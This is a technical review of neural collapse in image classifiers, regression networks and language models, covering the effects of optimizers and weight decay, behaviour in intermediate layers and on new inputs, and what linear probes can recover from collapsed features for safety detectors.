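It is less clear whether having many classes prevents collapse. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* found no collapse in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with any of three optimizer settings, and attributes this to switching from cross-entropy to squared error midway through training. But the fully connected networks of Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, which used squared error throughout, reached a very low NC1 on CIFAR-100, so a hundred classes do not by themselves prevent collapse.

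Under the right conditions, collapse is repeatable. In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), NC1 fell below 0.01 between epochs 335 and 360 in all five networks trained on MNIST from different random starts. NC2 and NC3 rebounded after that point, so a network that has passed an NC1 threshold may still move away from the simplex.

### Why the optimizer matters

Zhu and colleagues found collapse with SGD, Adam and L-BFGS, and concluded that it comes from the shape of the loss, not from the optimizer. Zhao and colleagues tested this more widely. They planned 3,888 runs, covering two small convolutional networks (ResNet9 and VGG9), three datasets, six optimizers and 108 combinations of learning rate, momentum and weight decay. They analysed the roughly 2,500 runs that reached 99% training accuracy.

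The six optimizers are three pairs that differ in how they apply weight decay. Write L for the loss, W for the weights, η for the learning rate, λ for the decay strength and A for the optimizer's processing of the gradient:

- coupled decay (SGD, Adam, Signum): W ← W − η A(∇L + λW)
- decoupled decay (SGDW, AdamW, SignumW): W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η A(∇L)

Coupled and decoupled weight decay are equivalent under plain SGD, which uses the gradient unchanged. They differ under Adam, which divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of that entry's size, and under Signum, which averages the gradient over recent steps and keeps only the sign of each entry. These optimizers transform the coupled decay term along with the gradient but leave the decoupled term unchanged.

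#### The NC0 diagnostic

Zhao and colleagues introduced NC0 to distinguish real collapse from metrics that merely level off at small values. NC0 is the length of the sum of the head's weight vectors, divided by the number of features. The centred class means sum to zero by construction, and if NC3 holds, the weight vectors are scaled copies of them, so the weight vectors must also sum to zero, relative to their size. An NC0 that stays well above zero therefore rules out full collapse, but an NC0 of zero is not enough to show it. NC0 can also rise simply because the weights grow, but dividing it by their size left the trends almost unchanged in runs with weight decay.

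NC0 is also easier to analyse than the other metrics. For one training example with features h, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to w_c is (P_c − y_c)h, where P_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels each sum to one, so these gradients sum to zero over the classes. With SGD, the loss therefore doesn't change the sum of the weight vectors, and only weight decay shrinks it. Decoupled weight decay multiplies the sum by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient.

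Adaptive optimizers break this cancellation by rescaling each entry separately. Zhao and colleagues proved this for sign gradient descent, a special case of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. They fixed the features at a simplex in C dimensions, with one coordinate for each class, and trained only the head. Each coordinate of the gradient is then negative for one class and positive for the other C − 1, so the signs sum to C − 2. With decoupled weight decay of strength λ, every coordinate of the sum of the weight vectors converges to −(C−2)/λ.

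The head itself settles at +1/λ on the diagonal and −1/λ everywhere else. Its cosine with the class-mean matrix is 2√(C−1)/C, which gives these values:

| Classes | Cosine between head and class means | NC3 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 1.37 |

In this simplified setting, decoupled decay does no harm with two classes, but with a thousand it leaves the head almost unrelated to the class means. Coupled decay avoids this problem because it adds λW to the gradient before taking the sign. Once a weight grows large enough, its decay term outweighs the loss gradient and reverses the step. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum can then return to zero if the learning rate shrinks suitably.

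#### What the runs showed

The table gives the final metrics for ResNet9 on Fashion-MNIST, with settings close to those of the original neural collapse study. Brackets show the change since initialization.

| Optimizer | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 | NC0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.29 (−63.0%) | 0.35 (−75.1%) | 0.0002 |
| SGDW | 0.26 (−96.3%) | 0.46 (−42.4%) | 0.80 (−43.5%) | 0.55 |
| Adam | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 (−63.9%) | 0.29 (−79.5%) | 0.34 |
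| AdamW | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.54 (−32.4%) | 0.78 (−45.2%) | 5.33 |
| Signum | 0.13 (−98.1%) | 0.50 (−36.8%) | 0.58 (−59.0%) | 0.78 |
| SignumW | 0.30 (−95.7%) | 1.15 (+44.2%) | 1.40 (−1.2%) | 3,186 |

NC1 fell by more than 95% with every optimizer, but NC2 and NC3 did not fall with it. With AdamW, NC1 fell by 97% while NC2 and NC3 stayed at 0.54 and 0.78. With SignumW, NC3 ended at 1.40, about the value expected for two unrelated matrices.

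The gap between SGD and SGDW probably comes only from a difference in decay strength. Momentum accumulates coupled decay along with past gradients, so at a momentum of 0.9, coupled decay is about ten times as strong as decoupled decay with the same λ. When Zhao and colleagues picked the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimizer, SGDW did slightly better than SGD, with an NC1 of 0.01, an NC2 of 0.15 and an NC3 of 0.10.

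The best AdamW run reached an NC1 of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, as low as any optimizer reached in the comparison, but its NC3 was 0.49 and its NC0 rose to 8.09. AdamW can therefore produce tight, evenly spaced clusters of features without aligning the head to them. Training for 2,000 epochs instead of 200 lowered NC1 and NC2 for some AdamW settings but barely changed NC0 or NC3.

A safety detector that measures distances to class means needs only the clusters, which AdamW can produce. If it uses the head's weight vectors in place of the class means, it needs NC3, which AdamW did not produce in these runs.

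Removing weight decay also hindered collapse. After 2,000 epochs of SGD without it, the lowest NC1 was about 0.2 and the lowest NC3 about 0.7, compared with 0.02 and 0.13 after 200 epochs with weight decay. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that very long training might still close the gap.

One of their experiments provides the comparison missing from the founding study by varying the proportions of coupled and decoupled weight decay while keeping the total fixed. A larger coupled share steadily improved NC0, NC2 and NC3 but hardly changed validation accuracy, so more complete collapse did not make the network more accurate, at least in this setting.

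### Vision transformers

The optimizer results matter for transformers because developers commonly train them with AdamW. Zhao and colleagues ran preliminary tests on small vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. They report that the results largely agree with their main findings. But they kept every run with at least 50% training accuracy, so some may never have reached the terminal phase. NC3 fell and then rose as weight decay increased, for both Adam and AdamW.

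*Neural Collapse Dynamics* has a clearer result on an easier task. Three small vision transformers trained on MNIST with AdamW reached an NC1 between 0.015 and 0.021, and the cosines between their class means were on average within about 0.05 of the simplex value. This is consistent with the best AdamW run of Zhao and colleagues, in which the features also collapsed. However, *Neural Collapse Dynamics* gives no NC3 value for the transformers, so we don't know whether their classifier weights aligned with the class means.

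Súkeník and colleagues proved that optimal deep transformers are nearly collapsed, but their theorem concerns the minimum of a loss with an L2 penalty, which is not the loss that AdamW's decoupled weight decay minimizes. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether transformers trained with AdamW collapse. Zhao and colleagues also found that AdamW did not produce full collapse in a standard ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, so the problem is not limited to small datasets.

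### Training examples and new inputs

Hui and colleagues trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks on five datasets until the loss was close to zero, and measured collapse separately on training and test images. The within-class spread of the test features, relative to the distances between classes, did not become negligible in any setting. The training features also kept noticeable spread in some cases, such as VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10.

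To check for weak test collapse (clusters that need not match the true classes), they grouped the test features with a clustering algorithm and measured the spread around the cluster centres. This spread was smaller than the spread around the true class means, but it did not vanish either.

When Hui and colleagues increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the spread of test features fell, meaning they collapsed more, while the spread of training features rose. They expect the training spread to reach zero for every set size if training continues forever, so its rise may only mean that features take longer to collapse when the training set is larger. They also warn against crediting test collapse for the better accuracy that came with more data, since a network with widely scattered test features would make more mistakes anyway.

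NC4 is the exception, because Papyan and colleagues measured it on test images and found that the head and the nearest-class-mean rule increasingly agreed. The two can agree even when features are widely spread, as long as each feature stays closest to the mean of the class the head chooses.

According to *CÆNL* (2026), Hong and Ling later showed that shallow ReLU networks can show neural collapse and still generalize poorly to new data when the signal in the data is weak.

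If a detector's designer sets its threshold from the distances between training examples and their class means, the detector will reject many ordinary new inputs, because their features lie farther from those means. The designer needs to set the threshold using data that the network has not trained on.

Some networks may not collapse even on their training data. Hui and colleagues point out that a model trained for less than one epoch never revisits an example and does not fit its training set, so it has no terminal phase. They note that developers often train this way on very large internet datasets.

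### Earlier layers

A weaker form of collapse also appears in layers before the last. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured activations throughout fully connected, VGG and ResNet networks trained with squared error on five image datasets. Most layers showed some collapse, and deeper layers usually showed more.

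The spread within classes (NC1) fell through the early layers and then levelled off, while the class means (NC2) kept moving apart up to the last layer, with the angles between them approaching those of a simplex.

Parker and colleagues also compared the nearest-class-mean rule at each layer with the network's final output. On MNIST and SVHN, the two agreed on every training example well before the last layer. On CIFAR-100, they agreed only in the final layers, which suggests that harder tasks use more of the network's depth.

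CIFAR-100 was also the exception for NC1, since the spread within classes did not fall significantly over training. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto used the same fully connected design and found that NC1 fell with depth, and at every layer with further training, including on CIFAR-100. The exception may therefore be due more to how the earlier networks trained than to the dataset.

In a network with three hidden layers trained on 1,000 MNIST images, Hui and colleagues saw the last hidden layer collapse first and most, the one before it later and less, and the first hidden layer least. They call this cascading collapse and describe the evidence as preliminary. It is unclear whether the earlier layers would eventually collapse completely or keep some spread.

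These layer-by-layer measurements all come from training images. They suggest that middle-layer activations keep more variation within each class than the final features do, which matters when choosing where to place a probe.

### Rare classes and wrong labels

When classes differ in size, NC1 can still hold, but the class means no longer form the regular simplex of NC2. In the unconstrained features model, the convexity argument for NC1 works for classes of any size, but NC2 depends on symmetry between the classes, which unequal sizes break.

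The extreme case is minority collapse, which Fang and colleagues identified in their layer-peeled model. Once class imbalance passes a threshold, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge, and the network can no longer distinguish those classes. The unconstrained features model shows why this can happen.

Suppose that two rare classes with m examples each share one weight vector w and one feature vector h, in a dataset of N examples. To separate them, change the weight vectors to w ± δ and the features to h ± ε, where δ and ε point in the same new direction. Each class's own score then rises by s/2 and the other's falls by s/2, where s = 2⟨δ, ε⟩. For small s:

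- the average loss falls by (m/N)s
- the penalty rises by λ_W‖δ‖² + mλ_H‖ε‖², which is at least s√(mλ_Wλ_H)

Separating the classes is worthwhile only if m/N > √(mλ_Wλ_H), or m > λ_Wλ_H N². The benefit grows in proportion to m, but the penalty grows only with √m, so small classes stay merged. With λ_W = 0.01, λ_H = 0.0001 and 10,000 examples in total, two classes stay merged if each has 100 examples or fewer.

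The exact threshold does not apply to a real network, because λ_H only stands in for weight decay on the earlier layers. But if several kinds of harmful examples are rare in the training data, strong weight decay could still push their features together, and a monitoring tool that relies on those features could not tell the kinds apart.

Wrong labels have a different effect. A network that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones, so the features of a cat image labelled as a dog move to the dog mean. This follows from the same model and agrees with Zhu and colleagues' finding that networks can collapse on completely random labels. A detector that measures distance to the mean of the labelled class would then not flag the mislabelled image.

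Contradictory labels do prevent collapse. If the same image appears ten times, seven times labeled as a cat and three times as a dog, the network has to give all ten copies the same features. Without penalties, cross-entropy is lowest when the network assigns the image a 70% probability of being a cat, so the image's features must differ from those of an unambiguous cat.

### Networks that predict numbers

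Regression networks predict continuous quantities, such as a steering angle, so they have no classes around which features could gather. Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, define a counterpart for a network that predicts t numbers. At a collapsed layer:

- nearly all the variation in the activations lies along t directions
- within those directions, the activations match the structure of the targets, up to rotation and scale
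- the layer's weights read from the same directions
- a linear rule can predict the targets from the activations about as well as the whole network does

These properties appeared together in the top layers of fully connected networks that imitate the movements of simulated robots, and of ResNets that estimate either a person's age from a photograph or a car's speed and steering angle. Like collapse in classifiers, the pattern required weight decay.

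The collapsed activations preserve continuous variation, unlike those of a classifier. In the driving network, they lie close to a plane in which each input's position reflects its speed and steering angle. A probe could recover those two quantities precisely, but it would have to recover anything unrelated to them from the small variation outside the plane.

### Conditions compared

The table sorts the conditions by how much of the pattern appears. "Fully" means NC1, NC2 and NC3 are all close to the lowest values researchers have observed.

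| Extent | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fully | Last layer, training images, equal classes, SGD or Adam with suitable coupled weight decay | Papyan and colleagues; Zhao and colleagues |
| Partly | AdamW: NC1 and NC2 can become very low, but NC3 does not | Zhao and colleagues |
| Partly | Small vision transformers on MNIST: low NC1 and NC2, NC3 unknown | *Neural Collapse Dynamics* |
| Partly | Earlier layers: weaker collapse, usually increasing with depth | Parker and colleagues; Hui and colleagues |
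| Partly | Unequal classes: NC1 can hold, but the simplex is distorted and rare classes may merge | Unconstrained features model; Fang and colleagues |
| Partly | Regression: activations shrink to the target directions, not to points | Rangamani and Unal |
| Fails | SignumW: NC1 falls, but there is no simplex and no alignment | Zhao and colleagues |
| Fails | SGD without weight decay, within 2,000 epochs | Zhao and colleagues |
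| Fails | Most SiLU networks on SVHN after 80 epochs | *The Sign Code* |
| Fails | New inputs: the spread within classes remains, though NC4 largely holds | Hui and colleagues; Papyan and colleagues |

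## Do language models collapse in the same way?

Language models share some tendencies with collapsed image classifiers, but no language model that researchers have measured comes close to full collapse. Most of the variation in their late-layer activations is between contexts that lead to the same next word, and this is the variation that should disappear under NC1. Researchers disagree on whether longer training would remove this variation or whether the model needs it to predict well.

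### Next-token prediction as classification

A language model predicts the next token from the text so far, which is a classification problem with one class for each token in the vocabulary. The features are the last layer's activations at the current position, and the head has one weight vector per token. Each class contains the contexts followed by the same token, so the class mean of "dog" is the average feature vector over every position where "dog" comes next.

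*Linguistic Collapse* lists four conditions under which collapse usually appears. Next-token prediction breaks all of them:

- The classes outnumber the dimensions. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and Llama 3.1 one of about 128,000, far more than the width of their last layers.
- The classes have very unequal sizes. In TinyStories, a set of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated, a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000.
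- One context can have several valid continuations. Over half the sequences in TinyStories begin with "Once upon a time", but a comma follows in only about three-quarters of those.
- Training has no terminal phase. Developers rarely train a language model for more than a few passes over the data.

The first condition alone rules out a simplex. The matrix of dot products between C unit vectors in d dimensions has trace C and at most d nonzero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least C²/d. Removing the C ones on the diagonal and dividing by the number of ordered pairs gives

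average squared cosine ≥ (C − d) / (d(C − 1)).

With 29,233 tokens in 1,024 dimensions, the typical cosine therefore has an absolute value of at least 0.031, about 900 times that of the simplex value, −0.00003. In 64 dimensions, it is at least 0.125.

A context that can be followed by several different tokens conflicts with NC1 for the same reason that an image with contradictory labels does. The feature vector for "Once upon a time" can't equal the class means of all the tokens that follow it unless those means coincide.

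However, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) point out in *Structure Before Collapse* that a long context almost never appears twice with different continuations, so most contexts in training effectively have one correct label. A large enough model trained for long enough could therefore fit every example and might collapse. For long contexts, the lack of a terminal phase of training may do more to prevent collapse than conflicting labels do.

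### Small models trained on stories

Wu and Papyan carried out the first broad study of collapse in language models. They trained 230 transformers with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, which uses 29,233 different tokens. The models had 1 to 12 layers and widths of 64 to 1,024, and trained for up to ten epochs with weak or strong weight decay.

To separate collapse from model size, they also compared 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. The last two columns of the table show how closely each property tracked validation loss among these copies.

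| Property | Change with model size and training | R² with validation loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC1: spread within classes | falls | 0.19 | 0.049 |
| NC2: equal lengths | improves | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| NC2: equal angles | mixed | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | improves steadily | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| NC3: head aligned with class means | little change | 0.32 | 0.006 |
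| Similar alignment for every class | improves | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| NC4: head agrees with nearest class mean | improves | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

Wu and Papyan measured how evenly the class means spread over a sphere, because an even spread is still possible when there are too many classes to form a simplex. This evenness improved more consistently than the ordinary NC2 metrics. The average cosine between class means fell to about 0.001, but the variation relative to that average rose. That ratio is hard to interpret because centring already pushes the average towards zero.

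As models grew, the head's alignment with the class means became more uniform across tokens but did not improve. Alignment can be uniform even if it is poor for every token.

The comparison between copies is suggestive but limited. Three of the seven correlations remain significant after a standard correction for running seven tests, and the correlation for NC1 isn't one of them. All the copies had the same small architecture and trained for one epoch.

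The fall in NC1 with model size may also overstate collapse, because the metric depends on the length of the feature vectors. Wu and Papyan divided the variance by the fourth power of the distance between class means, instead of the square, to emphasise pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart. Doubling the length of every feature vector therefore cuts the metric to a quarter, although the relative spread is unchanged. They found that class means get longer in wider models, so longer vectors may explain some of the fall.

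Abrahao found this problem in his own earlier work, where he had used the same kind of metric and reported a 145-fold improvement from the smallest to the largest model in one family. The difference in the models' widths alone accounted for a factor of (4096/512)² = 64. With the usual squared distance, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

### Where the variance goes

Abrahao avoids the problem by measuring shares of the total variance, which do not depend on the vectors' length. He analysed 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He ran them on Wikipedia text, recorded the activations at the second-to-last layer and grouped them by the next token. He sorted the tokens into ten categories by clustering their class means.

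The total variance splits exactly into three parts. Suppose one category contains the days of the week:

- within-token variance is the spread among all the contexts that "Monday" follows
- token identity is the spread between the means of "Monday", "Tuesday" and the other days
- category structure is the distance of the weekday average from the average over all tokens, combined with the same distance for every other category

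| Model | Within token | Token identity | Category structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |

In 13 of the 14 models, the within-token share of the variance was between 79% and 91%, and category structure made up only 4% to 12%. In these models, the variance within classes was about 4 to 11 times the variance between classes, whereas this ratio approaches zero in a collapsed classifier. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose class means lie almost along a single line.

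The shares showed no consistent trend with model size. They also changed little when Abrahao raised the number of tokens from about 500 to about 25,000, or when he switched to more varied text. Category structure was about ten times weaker in untrained models, so training produces some of it.

The clusters look less impressive when compared with random baselines. When all 25,000 or so tokens were included, clustering the class means gave categories hundreds of times tighter than shuffled ones. But the real data beat random points with the same overall covariance and no linguistic content by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.75. Abrahao notes that this second baseline is strict, because the covariance it copies already includes directions that real categories create.

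### Weight decay and the size of a category

Weight decay also pushes language models away from an even simplex. Write w̄_k for the average weight vector of category k and |S_k| for the number of different tokens in it. The penalty on the head then splits exactly:

Σ_c ‖w_c‖² = Σ_k |S_k| ‖w̄_k‖² + Σ_c ‖w_c − w̄_k(c)‖².

Lengthening a category's average vector therefore costs more if the category contains more tokens, however often they occur.

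For example, suppose two categories have 10 and 40 tokens. Choosing between them depends only on the difference Δ between their average vectors. If the averages are at Δ/2 and −Δ/2, their squared lengths, counted once per token, add up to 12.5‖Δ‖². Placing the smaller category's average at 0.8Δ and the larger category's at −0.2Δ reduces the total to 8‖Δ‖², the minimum for a given Δ. The smaller category's vector is then four times as long as the larger category's.

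Abrahao proves this rule for two categories under the simplifying assumption that context doesn't affect the choice of token within a category. With more categories, the same ordering usually holds but isn't exact. In four pretrained models, categories with more tokens had shorter average weight vectors in all 24 comparisons.

This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that weight decay is the cause. The average of many vectors that point in different directions tends to be short anyway, and Abrahao did not train models with different amounts of weight decay. The effect was also much weaker than the two-category formula predicts.

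### How category structure changes during pretraining

In saved checkpoints of the Pythia models, category structure accounted for about 3% of the variance during the first 16 training steps, then rose sharply between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15% to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes tested, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but in Pythia-1B it kept falling.

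Abrahao repeated the measurement on OLMo-2-1B, a model from another family, after fixing four criteria in advance.

| Training tokens | Category share in OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

The results met three of the four criteria. The fourth required a standard measure of spread within categories to rise by at least 30% after its early low point, but it rose by 21%.

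Abrahao defined the categories from each model's final checkpoint, which could by itself make category structure seem to return near the end of training. Grouping tokens by part of speech avoids this problem. In OLMo-2, it gave the same pattern, with a peak of 12.8%, a low of 5.0% and a recovery to 8.4%.

The within-token share moved in the opposite direction. In Pythia, it fell to about 67% during the early peak, then rose above 83% while the models' predictions kept improving. In image classifiers, by contrast, the spread within classes keeps shrinking late in training.

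### Why context requires spread

Abrahao argues that the remaining variance stores information about the context. His main theoretical argument is an information floor, the minimum spread the features need if the choice between tokens depends on context.

Suppose a category contains only "is" and "are", half its contexts have a singular subject and half a plural one, and the model gives "is" a probability of 90% after a singular subject and 10% after a plural one. The probability of "is" depends on the score difference ⟨u, h⟩, where u = w_is − w_are. This difference must be about +2.2 in singular contexts and −2.2 in plural ones.

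If all these contexts had the same features, the score difference would be constant, and the model could do no better than 50% every time. The features of the two groups must therefore be at least 4.4/‖u‖ apart. Longer weight vectors allow a smaller gap, but weight decay limits their length.

The general result for two tokens is

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

D is the total variance of the features in the category's contexts, q̄ is the average probability of one of the tokens, and R is the largest allowed length of u. I is the information the context gives about which token comes next. In the example, q̄ = 0.5 and I ≈ 0.37 nats, so the floor is about 1.5/R², while the actual variance along u is at least 4.8/R². If the context gave no information, the floor would be zero and the features could collapse.

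The proof uses the fact that the logistic function, which turns the score difference into a probability, never has a slope above 1/4. The score differences must therefore be spread at least four times as widely as the probabilities, and a weight vector of limited length can produce that spread only if the features are spread out too.

Abrahao proved the lower bound only for a category of two tokens. The version for larger categories is a conjecture, and he expects the bound to be between 10,000 and 100,000 times weaker for a category of 500 tokens.

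### Unfinished collapse or stored context?

If the leftover variance is due to unfinished collapse, larger models and longer training should reduce it. Wu and Papyan saw such a reduction, but their metric exaggerates it. Abrahao found no consistent reduction with model size, and in the Pythia models the within-token share of variance grew over most of training. So pretraining does not seem to be slowly completing the collapse.

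A more basic reason to also expect spread is that contexts with the same next token can differ in their other plausible continuations. "The capital of France is" and "My favourite city is" can both lead to "Paris", but the second has many other plausible endings. If both contexts had identical features, the model would give them the same probabilities for every token. A model that predicts the whole range of continuations well must therefore give the two contexts different features.

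Abrahao also estimated, in four models, how much the context helps to choose between the tokens of each category. In all 16 combinations of model and grouping, token means lay further apart in categories where the context helped more. The result held when he estimated this from word counts instead of the model's own probabilities. For categories based on parts of speech, one model's estimates also predicted the spread of token means in another model.

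However, this relationship involves token identity, which makes up only 4% to 13% of the variance. Within-token variance, the largest part at 79% to 91%, did not track the same information. Abrahao suggests that it also stores context for the rest of the prediction, which is plausible, but his correlations do not test this. Stored context is a strong explanation of why language models can't fully collapse while predicting well, but it is still unknown how much of the within-token variance the model needs.

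The outcome also depends on the training data. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every context has one correct label. In one, the 800 inputs describe coloured shapes, such as a dark red small circle, and the eight labels are combinations of colour and shape, such as "red circle". Early in training, the features of red circles and red squares were similar because they shared a colour. After up to 10,000 epochs, this similarity had faded, especially in larger models, and the features had moved towards a simplex.

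This is compatible with the partial return of category structure in Pythia and OLMo-2, because the artificial task repeats the same 800 examples thousands of times, while pretraining covers vast amounts of text only a few times. Training a language model on a small dataset for very many epochs could bring it closer to the artificial case. Even then, similarities between inputs could remain visible in earlier layers after fading near the output.

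### Do categories form simplices?

Other research describes categories in language models as simplices, but in a weaker sense than NC2. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies 957 concepts in Google's Gemma model. It reports that a simple set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms a simplex. It also finds that the direction from a general concept to a more specific one, such as animal to mammal, is perpendicular to the general concept's vector.

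These vectors come from the head's weight vectors after whitening, which gives the weight vectors equal variance in every direction. In the ordinary geometric sense used here, four points form a simplex whenever they don't all lie in one plane, even if the distances between them are unequal. NC2 also requires equal lengths and equal angles.

Almost any small set of points in a high-dimensional space meets the weaker definition. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows this with categories made of unrelated objects, which also formed simplices. Real animal categories still formed simplices when random numbers replaced the trained weight vectors. Finding a simplex is therefore almost no evidence of what the model has learned.

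The perpendicular directions have a similar problem. Suppose whitening makes the vectors a, b and c of three tokens perpendicular to each other, each with length one, and someone invents a category containing all three. The category's vector is the average, (a + b + c)/3. The direction from the category to its member a is a − (a + b + c)/3, and its dot product with the category vector is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the two are perpendicular even though the category is meaningless.

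Real vocabularies have too many tokens for whitening to make every pair exactly perpendicular. But the layer in the Gemma model has 2,048 dimensions, and even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in that many dimensions, so approximate versions of the result also appear by default. For instance, words for joy were almost perpendicular to sadness, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

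In the 2025 version of their paper, Park and colleagues describe categories as polytopes, a broader class of shapes that includes simplices, and add results for LLaMA-3. They also compared the similarities between concept vectors with distances in WordNet, a database of word meanings, and with shuffled vectors. Such comparisons can show whether the model has learned relationships between concepts, which the simplex shape alone cannot show.

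Abrahao's baselines support the same conclusion. After he allowed for word frequency, the angles between his categories showed no more structure than those between random groupings. The remaining evidence supports modest category structure with uneven lengths, but not a regular simplex.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) cites the simplex result as a reason to look for boundaries between safe and unsafe text that are more complex than a single flat one. Such boundaries may still work well, but the simplex result does little to support them.

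### Classifiers fine-tuned on a few labels

Fine-tuning a language model to sort texts into a few classes restores much of the classical setting. A toxicity classifier, for example, has two classes and hundreds of feature dimensions, each text usually has one label, and developers can train it for several epochs. With two classes, only NC1 and NC3 can provide evidence of collapse.

The closest measurement contradicts the expectation of collapse. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to detect toxic comments and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even when training ran more than three times as long as usual. Its values on training and held-out texts were within a factor of ten of each other.

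The way the activations were measured weakens this result. For toxic comments, the vectors had 168,960 entries, 220 times BERT's width of 768, so they probably combine the activations at every token position. A BERT classifier's head normally uses the activations at only one position, and those could have collapsed while the activations elsewhere still varied.

Hill and colleagues also estimated NC1 from three random vectors, because the full matrices would have needed hundreds of gigabytes of memory. With two classes, the class means differ along a single direction, and the estimate from each run then has a typical error of at least 80%. A hundredfold fall in NC1 would probably still be visible, but smaller changes might not be.

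In *Collapsed Language Models Promote Fairness*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured neural collapse in BERT before and after three methods for reducing gender bias. They examined how BERT predicts gender-related words, so the classes were still vocabulary tokens. After each method, the alignment between the head and the class means varied less from word to word. But NC1 improved with only one method and worsened with the other two, so the results don't show a general collapse.

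No published study appears to have measured NC1 to NC4 in a modern safety classifier or a reward model, which scores responses during training. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines guard models, which screen text for harmful content. The collapse it describes is nearly the opposite of neural collapse, because safe and harmful inputs become harder to separate after further fine-tuning.

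Reward models may not fit the four properties at all. Developers usually train them on pairs of responses, and a response that wins one comparison can lose another, so it has no fixed class. The regression version of collapse may describe them better. If so, the features would shrink towards a line, where a response's position gives its score, and most other differences between responses would fade.

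## What can a linear probe still read from collapsed features?

If a network's features collapsed completely, a linear probe could read only the class label and whatever follows from it. Real networks keep small differences between examples of the same class, and a probe can often recover other properties from these differences. How well this works depends on the property, the layer and the classes the network was trained on. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

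### Probing for the trained label

Suppose a network has collapsed completely and someone trains a probe to tell class 1 from class 2. The probe's training data then contain only two distinct points, μ_1 and μ_2. A max-margin probe uses the shortest weight vector u with ⟨u, μ_1 − μ_2⟩ ≥ 2. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, and it reaches that limit only when the vectors point the same way. The shortest u is therefore

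u = 2(μ_1 − μ_2)/‖μ_1 − μ_2‖²,

and the probe's boundary lies halfway between the means.

Under NC3, μ_1 − μ_2 is a positive multiple of w_1 − w_2, the direction the head uses to separate these two classes. Under NC4, the head's boundary also lies halfway between the means. The probe and the head then give the same answer on every input, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the features contain information missing from the network's output.

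If features still vary within each class, the best probe direction can change. For two Gaussian classes with the same covariance Σ_W, it is Σ_W⁻¹(μ_1 − μ_2), which gives less weight to directions in which the features vary a lot. The probe and the head can also disagree when NC3 fails, as it did in networks trained with AdamW.

### Probing for another property

Exact collapse gives every input with label y the same feature vector, μ_y. Any probe, linear or not, must then give the same answer for all of them. The best it can do is to guess the most common value of the property in each class, which has an accuracy of

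Σ_c P(c) max_a P(a | c).

Here P(c) is the share of inputs in class c, and P(a | c) is the share of that class with value a. We call this the label-only baseline.

The baseline accuracy can be high. Suppose half of all requests to a chatbot are harmful, and 80% of the harmful requests but only 10% of the harmless ones mention a chemical. A probe on completely collapsed features could then detect mentions of chemicals with 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 90% = 85% accuracy, although the features contain nothing about chemicals beyond what harmfulness implies.

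Hui and colleagues consider a network trained to sort ten equally common kinds of image into two groups of five. If new images also collapsed onto two points, no classifier using these features could correctly identify the original kind of more than 20% of images. Their own experiments found no such collapse on new images, so the 20% is a baseline for comparison rather than a prediction about real networks.

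### When collapse is almost complete

A small remaining difference can be enough for an accurate probe. Suppose the features are

h = μ_y + ε(a·v + noise),

where a is a hidden property equal to +1 or −1, and v is a vector of length one, perpendicular to the differences between class means. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 along v, and ε = 0.01. If two class means lie one unit from their centre, the variance along v is about 8,000 times smaller than the variance between the classes. Most researchers would call this network collapsed.

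A probe that measures h along v gets ε(a + 0.5z), where z is standard normal noise. When a = +1, the sign is correct if z > −2, which happens 97.7% of the time. The factor ε shrinks the signal and the noise equally, so accuracy stays the same however small ε is.

The probe loses accuracy if some noise comes from outside the features and doesn't shrink with them. With outside noise of standard deviation 0.05, the total noise at ε = 0.01 is √(0.005² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.050. The signal is a fifth of that, so accuracy falls to about 58%.

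| ε | Accuracy without outside noise | Accuracy with outside noise of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
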